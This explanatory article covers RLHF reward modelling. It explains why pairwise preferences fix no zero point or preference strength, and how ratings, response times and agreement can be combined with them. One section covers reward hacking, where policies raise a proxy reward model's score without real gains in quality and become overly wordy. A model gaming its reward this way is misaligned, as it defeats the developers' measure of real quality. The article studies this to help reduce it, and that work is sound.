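# Combining a Second Reward Signal with a Preference-Trained Reward Model in RLHF

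## What a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. These judgements usually come as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Developers often have other information about answer quality too, such as ratings, thumbs-up clicks or a test of whether code runs. How they should add this second signal depends on what a reward model can and cannot learn from preference pairs.

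### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single score for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next word. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

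That last step maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from.

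Later recipes add stages around this core, and using a second signal is now ordinary practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3, an open recipe that uses about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1's final stage combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models.

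### From a choice to a score

The rule that turns choices into scores is older than computing. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a hidden score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

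Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, give a real pair of answers to the question of who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions can change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose a reward model scores it 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (invented numbers). The difference is 1.5, so the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the rater had picked Zuma, the label would have had probability 0.18 and the loss would have been 1.70. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model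 gave to the opposite label, so it would have been about four and a half times as large if the rater had picked Zuma.

### No zero, and no strength

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant C(x) added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, even if C(x) varies greatly between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this in one line, since C(x) appears in both scores and cancels in the subtraction. A score of 2.0 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, or even that it is better than an answer to another prompt with a score of 1.0.

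Developers usually choose the reward's zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a constant to the rewards so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0. The same constant applies to the whole dataset, so the separate constant for each prompt is still arbitrary.

The labels also omit preference strength. A rater who finds the Ramaphosa answer slightly better and a rater who finds the Zuma answer outrageous give the same label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the observation that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, so standard RLHF has to infer the strength by generalising across comparisons.

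The gaps between a trained reward model's scores vary in size, partly because annotators disagree more about some pairs of answers than others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the usual assumption that every answer has a true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Under this assumption, a gap of 1.5 means that about 82 raters in 100 would choose the higher-scoring answer, but it doesn't measure how strongly they would prefer it.

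A reward model has to extrapolate because its training data contains too few comparisons to estimate each answer's score separately. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by user votes. The arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical reward-model dataset has one comparison for every two answers, so the reward model infers an answer's score from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

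### Why one signal can live with this

With a single reward model the missing zero costs nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), best known for a method that skips the separate reward model, gives the reason. The best policy under the objective above is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, and the policy comes out unchanged.

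The size of the gap between two answers' rewards affects training with a KL penalty. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 20. The correct order is enough for picking the best of several answers but not for this kind of training, so Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model needs only the correct order is too broad. Developers do tune β by trial, however, which compensates for any error in the overall scale of the rewards.

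This reassurance no longer holds with a second signal. Suppose another reward model, trained on preferences for brevity, scores the Ramaphosa answer 0.3 and the Zuma answer 0.8.

| How the developer combines the two scores | Ramaphosa answer | Zuma answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 2.3 | 1.3 | Ramaphosa |
| Take the lower | 0.3 | 0.5 | Zuma |
| Add 10 to both brevity scores, then add | 12.3 | 11.3 | Ramaphosa |
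| Add 10 to both brevity scores, then take the lower | 2.0 | 0.5 | Ramaphosa |
| Multiply the brevity scores by 4, then add | 3.2 | 3.7 | Zuma |

The brevity model fits its training data equally well with or without the extra 10, yet under the "take the lower" rule the extra 10 decides which answer wins. A weighted sum avoids this problem because the sum of two prompt-dependent constants is just another prompt-dependent constant. But it is sensitive to scale. One unit of score is one unit of log odds among a particular group of raters, and a group that agrees more will produce wider gaps between the same answers. The weight on the second signal therefore can't be interpreted without checking both scales.

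*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) states that any non-linear transformation of the scores is sensitive to the per-prompt constant C(x). *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) addresses this problem for the minimum and the median of several reward models' scores, which are meaningless if each model has its own constants. It adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Wang et al. instead subtract the score of a reference answer before transforming. A model trained on labels for single answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", needs neither correction, because such labels set the zero point of its scores.

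### Reward hacking and how researchers measure it

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Detecting it requires knowing the true quality of answers, and asking people to judge every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for human judgement and that the policy never trains against. This 6-billion-parameter model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

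They then optimised against the small models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n: sample n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n changes no weights, and its distance from the starting model has a simple formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL price). The curve rises, peaks and falls: past some point, harder selection on the proxy picks worse answers. The team settled on this form using n up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance in their setting and acted much like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

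More preference pairs increase the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. If data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the gain by about 12%.

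That is a decent argument for collecting something other than more pairs. But in the theoretical model behind the formula, the ceiling depends on how many different answers raters have seen, so richer labels on the same answers could bring a policy closer to the ceiling without raising it. The model also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so it leaves out generalisation, where information about preference strength would plausibly help most.

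### What a second signal can be

The data collected to train a reward model sometimes already includes a second signal. InstructGPT's labellers also gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had faults such as violent content, but the reward model's loss used only the comparisons.

| Second signal | What it records | Has a zero of its own? | Usual relation to the preference pairs |
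|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One person's grade for one answer | Yes, though raters use the scale differently | Same quantity |
| Response time | How long a rater took to choose | No; it describes a pair | Same quantity, as a hint of strength |
| Annotator agreement | Share of raters who chose the same answer | Yes; an even split is a tie | Same quantity, as a hint of strength |
| User click | Thumbs up or down from a user | Yes | Unclear; users are not the raters |
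| Rule | Whether an answer breaks a written policy | Yes | Usually a different quantity |
| Automatic check | Whether code passes its tests or a sum is right | Yes | Overlaps: raters like correct answers but can't always spot them |
| Second reward model | A score learned from other data | Not if it learned from pairs | Either |

The last column matters most because the right way to handle a disagreement between two signals depends on whether they are evidence about the same quantity or measure different quantities that someone has to trade off.

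If both signals measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong. A developer should weight each by its reliability, which can be estimated from held-out labels. The clearest example is an ensemble of reward models trained on the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 such models per task, from five separate pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, the smallest models were almost equally accurate, at 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Combining the models' scores reduced reward hacking because their individual errors partly cancelled. Shared errors remained, and policies trained for summary quality still became too wordy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the policy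 converges on the one that suits the ensemble's average reward, including any bias the members share.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are different quantities, so even perfectly accurate reward models for each will still disagree when a user asks for something dangerous. The weight then sets how much helpfulness to give up for a gain in harmlessness, and no amount of data about either quantity can determine it. OpenAI changed this trade-off within the InstructGPT project, where labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

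Adding raw scores also determines how much of a gain on one property makes up for a loss on the other, even if nobody chose that trade-off. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both properties with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Each answer's scores add up to 4.39, so training on the sum doesn't favour the answer that is good at both.

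Averaging a safety signal into a quality score is a mistake because it treats a real safety problem as noise. The opposite mistake is to treat two measurements of the same quality as separate objectives to trade off, which rewards the policy twice for the same thing.

### Where the signals can meet

A developer can combine the signals at several points in the pipeline. The earliest is the reward model's training loss, where one model learns from both the pairs and the new labels, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with response times. The developer can also keep separate reward models and combine their scores later, most simply in a weighted sum.

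The developer can also combine the signals during reinforcement learning, when the algorithm converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an answer scored than a baseline. The developer can normalise each signal before adding them or normalise only the total. This choice arises in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt.

Some recent recipes train specialist models separately and distil them into one policy, rather than using a single combined reward for every skill. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, according to the RLHF textbook.

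The remaining option is to use one signal as a condition or constraint, for example by rewarding style only if the code passes its tests, or by maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A condition on a test result is easy to state because pass and fail are fixed. A condition on a preference reward, such as "only if the score exceeds 1", needs a zero point, which pairwise comparisons don't provide, so the developer first has to set one for each prompt.

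## Training one reward model on comparisons and ratings

Ratings are a natural second signal to add to the reward model's training loss because ratings and comparisons are both annotators' judgments of answer quality. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each rating relative to each comparison.

### One reward behind several kinds of label

A general answer comes from robotics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people pick better options more often. If a person picks option c from the set C, then

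P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). When the options are two answers and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. To model other kinds of feedback, only the set of options has to change. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", so this counts as a comparison between the two.

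To learn from several kinds of feedback at once, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities. Each kind has its own β, but all share the same r. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the losses simply add. A numerical rating fits the same scheme if it equals the reward plus a random error with standard deviation s:

loss = Σ over comparisons of −log σ(β · (r(preferred) − r(rejected))) + Σ over ratings of (rating − r)² / 2s²

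The second sum is squared error, and its weight depends on how reliable the raters are. A developer can estimate their reliability from how much they disagree about the same answer, instead of finding the weight by trial and error. Rating scales also need a conversion factor, because one point on a five-point scale does not equal one unit of log odds.

Suppose that, for the two earlier answers about the South African president, one person rates the Ramaphosa answer 4 and the Zuma answer 3, and another person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Let one rating point equal one unit of reward, with β and s both 1. With the ratings alone, the best gap between the two rewards is 1. With the comparison alone, there is no best gap, because a wider one always lowers the loss. With both, the best gap is 1.4. If the ratings were half as precise (s = 2), it would be about 2.0, because the ratings would constrain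 the gap less. If the second person had instead preferred the Zuma answer, that comparison would exactly cancel the one-point difference in ratings, and the best gap with s = 1 would be 0.

Ratings also supply the zero point that comparisons lack, since shifting every score by the same amount changes the rating loss.

The multiplication is valid only if the labels are independent given the true reward. If an annotator misreads an answer and then both rates and compares it, the product counts that one mistake twice. The rating term also assumes that people grade on a fixed scale. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore model a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected, and a low rating of a chatbot's answer might need to be modelled the same way.

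### Putting preference strength into the comparison loss

Testing whether ratings or comparisons are more useful requires both kinds of label on the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA released such a dataset with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Three to five annotators per task rated two answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it slightly better, better or much better. The team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

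The two kinds of label overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference (direction and strength together) and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Annotators gave both labels in one sitting, so some of that correlation may come from one label influencing the other, and the independence assumption is doubtful here. But the comparisons do add detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

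The team tried three losses for training on the comparisons. Each comparison has a marked strength m, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores m and uses only the difference between the reward model's scores, preferred answer minus rejected. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts m from that difference. The scaled loss, which NVIDIA devised, multiplies the whole Bradley–Terry loss by m.

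*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fourth option, a soft label. The instructions would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this answer, and the loss would use 0.75 as its target instead of 1. The table shows how hard each loss pushes on the two scores when the gap between them is already 1.5. A positive number widens the gap.

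| Loss | Formula | Push if "slightly better" | Push if "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Soft label | −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d) | −0.07 (z = 0.75) | 0.18 (z = 1) |

The scaled loss counts a "much better" label as three independent raters making the same choice, with their probabilities multiplied. This changes how much weight a pair gets in training but doesn't specify how wide the gap should be. The margin loss does, because it stays high until the gap exceeds m. A gap of 3 means odds of 20 to 1, which no annotator stated. The soft label narrows a gap of 1.5, because 75% agreement corresponds to a gap of only 1.1. It treats strength of preference as the share of people who would agree, which isn't the same as how much better one person finds the answer. Response times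 and measured agreement between annotators have the same problem.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

The NVIDIA team trained each version from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher, averaged over four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), so guessing gives 50.

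A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The team then used it as the starting point for training on comparisons.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Starting from the rating model improved every version by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but only the scaled version ended above the starting score of 93.0, and the plain version ended below it. The scaled version's 0.7-point gain is encouraging but small, since sampling error with this many test pairs is around half a point. The team reached 94.1 by extrapolating, which means moving the weights further in the direction that comparison training had already moved them.

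The left-hand column, which may be more useful to a developer, shows that ratings (93.0) and scaled comparisons (92.7) performed about equally well on the same answers, while the plain loss scored 1.2 points below the scaled one. Much of what ratings add to plain comparisons therefore seems to be information about how strongly annotators prefer one answer, which they can also give while comparing. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4, below the one trained on helpfulness alone.

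NVIDIA's model, with its score of 94.1, ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench on 1 October 2024. The next three scored 93.8, 93.5 and 93.3, so the benchmark could already barely separate the best models. Part of the difference it did measure was agreement with GPT-4. On the Chat-Hard subsets where GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers, NVIDIA's model was 11 to 19 points behind the second-placed model, but on the subsets with human labels it was within about 2 points. The ranking is more than two years old and is no guide to current reward models.

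Small differences on RewardBench also matter less than other training choices, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train a policy with two algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. On Arena Hard, where GPT-4 judges answers to difficult prompts, the starting model scored 55.7. PPO raised the score to 58.6 and REINFORCE raised it to 85.0. The REINFORCE-trained model's answers were about 27% longer than the starting model's.

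### Training on both at once

If a developer trains on ratings and then on comparisons, the later training can overwrite the earlier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both together, in a design they call SMORM. One language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, f(x, y), that represents them. Two small output layers, or heads, read this list. The preference head computes a single score, s = w · f(x, y). The rating head computes one score per attribute, a = W · f(x, y). The loss is the sum of the two usual losses:

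loss = average over preference pairs of −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) + average over rated answers of ‖a − ratings‖²

This design is looser than what Jeon and colleagues describe, because the two kinds of label train the same network but not the same reward. Its practical advantages are that the heads can use different units and that the pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts. But the ratings no longer fix the zero point of the preference score, which remains arbitrary, so a developer who needs an absolute threshold has to take it from the rating head.

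After training, a developer can use the preference head alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of both heads. Zhang and colleagues tested two base models with two sets of data. The smaller set has 40,000 preference pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback and 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA dataset to which the comparisons above belong. The larger has 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback's 240,000 answers, which a GPT model rated. These are the RewardBench scores:

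| Base model and data | Rating head: alone | Rating head: joint | Preference head: alone | Preference head: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, smaller | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2B, larger | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B, smaller | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B, larger | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |

Both heads improved in every setting. The largest gain, from 66.0 to 79.9, came almost entirely from two of the four categories. Safety rose from 54.3 to 83.6 and Chat from 71.8 to 94.4, while the other two rose by 1.7 points each. HelpSteer2 excludes unsafe content, so a model trained only on its ratings had little to learn about safety from and scored barely better than guessing in that category. The joint model had 40,000 more labelled pairs, which probably supplied the missing information about safety.

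Zhang and colleagues tested the joint loss more fairly by holding the data constant. They converted the ratings into preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both forms. The rating head's score rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. The joint loss therefore helps even without new labels, though both starting scores were about the level of guessing.

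The preference head's gains are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues took the scores for preference training alone from an earlier paper by another team, so differences in training set-up could account for part of the improvement. With Gemma-2B and the smaller dataset, the joint model's lead shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.5 when it is compared with the strongest competing method, which scored 69.5. These comparisons are also another reason to be wary of the margin loss, which scored about 2 points higher than the plain loss with Gemma-2B but 1.8 and 5.7 points lower with Mistral-7B.

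The paper's abstract also highlights a 7-billion-parameter model that outperforms a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model scored 89.0 to the larger model's 88.8, and it used learned attribute weights, which require another round of fitting to preference data.

Training policies against the reward models gives better evidence. GPT-4o compared answers to 500 prompts from a policy trained against the joint model's preference head and one trained against an ordinary preference model. With the smaller dataset, it chose the joint model's policy 75.7% of the time and the other 23.8%. Zhang and colleagues also used the joint model's rating head to score each policy's answers during training for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Under the ordinary model, complexity and verbosity rose while the other three scores fell. Under the joint model, all five rose. The GPT-4o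 comparison deserves more weight because the rating head shares a network with the reward that the joint model's policy was trained to raise.

### Why averaging two separate models can do worse

A simpler option is to train a preference model and a rating model separately and average their scores. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B, using 80,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 answers that also appeared in those pairs. They tested it on prompts from a different source and judged the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405, averaging produced worse answers than the preference model alone. It did better in reinforcement learning, where the gold score rose steadily, but the joint model beat it in both tests.

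Averaging in a weak second model can make the combined score less accurate than the first model's score alone. Suppose that both models' scores equal the true quality plus independent errors, and that the rating model's errors are twice as large as the preference model's. If the preference model's error variance is 1, the rating model's is 4, and the average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so the developer would do better to discard the rating model. With equal weights, a second model helps only if its errors are less than about 1.7 times as large as the first model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.3. Best-of-n makes the problem worse, because picking the top score out of 405 favours answers that a model has overrated.

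Weighting the models by reliability, 4 to 1 in favour of the preference model, solves the problem in this example. It reduces the variance to 0.8, which is lower than either model's variance alone. The separate β for each kind of feedback in Jeon and colleagues' formula also weights feedback by reliability. Using a plain average amounts to assuming that every source is equally reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the rating model's noise. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes pairs of answers that are written in the same style but differ in whether the key facts are right. A good rating model should score the right answer higher on correctness and about the same on verbosity and complexity. The table shows the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, averaged over pairs, with the variance in brackets.

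| Attribute | Rating model alone | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) |
| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) |

The rating model alone couldn't detect the factual error, and its complexity scores varied widely between answers of the same style. Averaging these scores with those of a preference model adds mostly noise. Joint training removed most of the noise in the two style attributes and produced a clear signal for the other three.

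Evidence from outside language models is also mixed. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten control environments such as walking robots and motorway driving. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged all six. The average matched the best single kind of feedback in the HalfCheetah environment, but in Walker2d it did no better than the typical single kind and sometimes worse. They tried giving less weight to reward models with more uncertain predictions, but suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. In preliminary tests, using a few selected kinds of feedback worked better than using all six.

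These results don't test a shared reward, since the six models were trained separately, but they do suggest caution about accuracy scores like RewardBench's. Metz and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one and found that the match predicted little about how well the resulting agent performed. In the Humanoid environment, rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward still trained agents to near-expert level, while in Ant, rewards that correlated well produced mediocre agents.

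### What the theory guarantees when labels conflict

Zhang and colleagues support their design with two theorems. The first concerns policies trained on the preference head alone and gives a floor for an answer's average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c · (preference score) − ε

The constant c is proportional to the total covariance between the attribute ratings and the preference score. The theorem assumes that this total isn't negative, which is reasonable for helpfulness or correctness. One attribute can have a negative covariance with the preference score as long as the others outweigh it. If the total is zero or negative, the proof sets c to 0 and the floor becomes −ε for every answer, however high its preference score, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

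The guarantee is fairly weak even when c is positive. Suppose c = 0.5 and ε = 1. An answer with a preference score of 2 then has a floor of 0 on its attribute score, and one with a preference score of 1 has a floor of −0.5. The second answer can still have the better attributes, because the floor is only a minimum. The proof also takes the shared network as given, so it would apply equally to a rating head fitted afterwards to a finished preference model, and it doesn't show that training the two together improves anything.

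The second theorem addresses that. Each additional kind of label carries information about the shared network's weights, which reduces the variance of the estimates. The proof uses the positive correlation to show that a squared term is above zero, but the square of a negative number is also positive. The argument actually requires a single setting of the network that fits both kinds of label, so that training on one doesn't bias the other. Conflicting labels can satisfy this condition. For example, if people prefer short answers and annotators rate verbosity, the network has to represent length for both purposes, and the two heads can weight it in opposite directions.

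The conflict becomes a problem when a developer averages the heads, because one rewards length and the other penalises it. In HelpSteer2, verbosity and complexity are two of the five attributes, so a plain mean gives them two-fifths of the weight in the rating score, even if no one wants longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the rating loss from 0.01 to 10. At 10, the preference head did slightly worse than a model trained on preferences alone, and at 0.01, the rating head did slightly worse than one trained on ratings alone. At the weights in between, both heads did better than those single-label models, so the exact weight seems to matter little when the labels broadly agree. They didn't test ratings that oppose the preferences.

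On RM-Bench pairs where the right answer was the concise one, the joint model's verbosity score was 0.33 higher for the right answer. Where the right answer was the detailed one, its verbosity score was 0.30 lower for the right answer. Both differences are the opposite of what a measure of verbosity should show. Unless the normalisation of the scores reversed the sign, training on preferences appears to have turned the verbosity score into something closer to approval. Anyone who plans to use the attribute scores separately, for instance to cap the length of answers, should check them against new ratings after joint training.

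## Using response time and annotator agreement to measure preference strength

Unlike ratings and strength labels, response time and annotator agreement don't require annotators to answer an extra question about each pair. Annotation software can record how long each choice takes, while measuring agreement requires more labels per pair. Both are indirect evidence of preference strength, so using them depends on assumptions about why some choices are quick or unanimous.

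### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain fast and slow choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing answers A and B gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The running total of evidence starts at zero and follows

E(τ) = u · τ + B(τ)

where τ is the time spent deciding, u is the reward difference r(A) − r(B), and B(τ) is random noise. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and chooses B when it reaches −a. A large difference drives the total to a boundary quickly. With a small one, the noise moves the total back and forth, and the choice is slower and less predictable. The height of the boundary represents caution: a cautious person waits for more evidence, so chooses more slowly but more consistently.

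Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model that gives two formulas:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(2au)

average decision time = (a/u) · tanh(au), or a² if u = 0

The first is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2au. The table shows what different gaps imply.

| Score gap | Share of choices for A | Average decision time, relative to a toss-up |
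|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

At a gap of 6, a developer would need about 400 choices to see a single dissent, so choices alone can hardly distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 12. The average decision time, however, is half as long at 12 as at 6. Near a toss-up, choices already vary a lot with the gap, so decision times add little information.

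### Recovering the size of the difference

If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing it by the average decision time gives

average choice / average decision time = u / a

With a = 1, a score gap of 1.5 gives 0.635 / 0.85 = 0.75, and a gap of 6 gives 0.995 / 0.33 = 3.0. The second result is four times the first, which matches the ratio of the two gaps.

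Li and colleagues compute both averages over repeated presentations of the same pair and fit a linear reward function to the ratios. They tested this by fitting the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulating a system with limited time to find each person's favourite option. The system made fewer errors on all three datasets when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. These were simulations built on fitted models, so the result depends on how well the diffusion model describes people.

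The ratio, u/a, also depends on caution. If two annotators have identical preferences, the more cautious one appears to have weaker preferences. Choices alone give 2au, which makes the more cautious annotator's preferences look stronger. An earlier estimator multiplies the two quantities to cancel a, but it performed less consistently than the ratio in Li and colleagues' tests.

Recorded response times also include the time spent taking in the options before deciding. Ignoring this made little difference in the same tests, but at least one of the datasets involved choosing between foods, whereas reading two long chatbot answers can take much longer than deciding between them.

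### Learning from pairs that appear only once

Preference datasets for language models rarely repeat a pair often enough to average its times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a model to predict the average time, t, for each pair. The simplest way to use the prediction is the loss

(choice − r · t)²

where r is the reward difference to be learned and a is 1. Any error in t passes straight into r. If the true difference is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too short, the best-fitting difference is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5.

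Their solution is a Neyman-orthogonal loss, which means that small errors in the auxiliary estimates have no first-order effect on the quantity of interest:

(choice − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

Here T is the time the person actually took and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Solving for the best r, with t* and r* as the true values, gives

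r − r* = (t* − t)/t · (r* − r₀)

The two errors multiply, so the result is accurate if either estimate is good. If the predicted time is again 20% too short and r₀ is 1.8, the learned difference is 2.05 instead of 2.5. An r₀ of 0 would leave it at 2.5.

For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward differences, while their method's error grows only polynomially. The orthogonal loss also did best in their experiments, including one on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing image-scoring model as the true reward, so the experiments test whether the method works when its assumptions hold. Orthogonality protects against badly predicted times, but it can't help if response time is only weakly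 related to preference strength.

### Adapting to a new person

Response times might also help a reward model adapt to a new person's preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer a few of a new person's choices and have it predict the next one without retraining. They prove that a simplified, single-layer transformer given only choices can fail at this even with unlimited examples. The average choice is a curved function of the reward difference, and this transformer can apply only one fixed linear transformation to its input, which can't undo the curve for everyone. Dividing choices by response times makes the relationship linear and removes the problem.

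With enough varied pairs, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's linear reward function from choices alone, so the paper goes too far in calling such adaptation fundamentally impossible. The proof therefore shows a limit of the simplified transformer, though the experiments suggest that larger models have similar difficulty in practice.

In simulations, a GPT-2 model trained on choices predicted 92.5% of choices correctly for people similar to those in its training data, but only 69.4% for a new type of person. With response times, accuracy rose to 87.5% for the new type and fell slightly, to 90.5%, for people similar to those in the training data.

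Sun, Xu and Wei also used real response times, from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices from a new group of people, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%, but with four it rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. This is evidence that real response times can contain information about preferences, but the participants were making simple choices in an experiment, and each had already rated every food.

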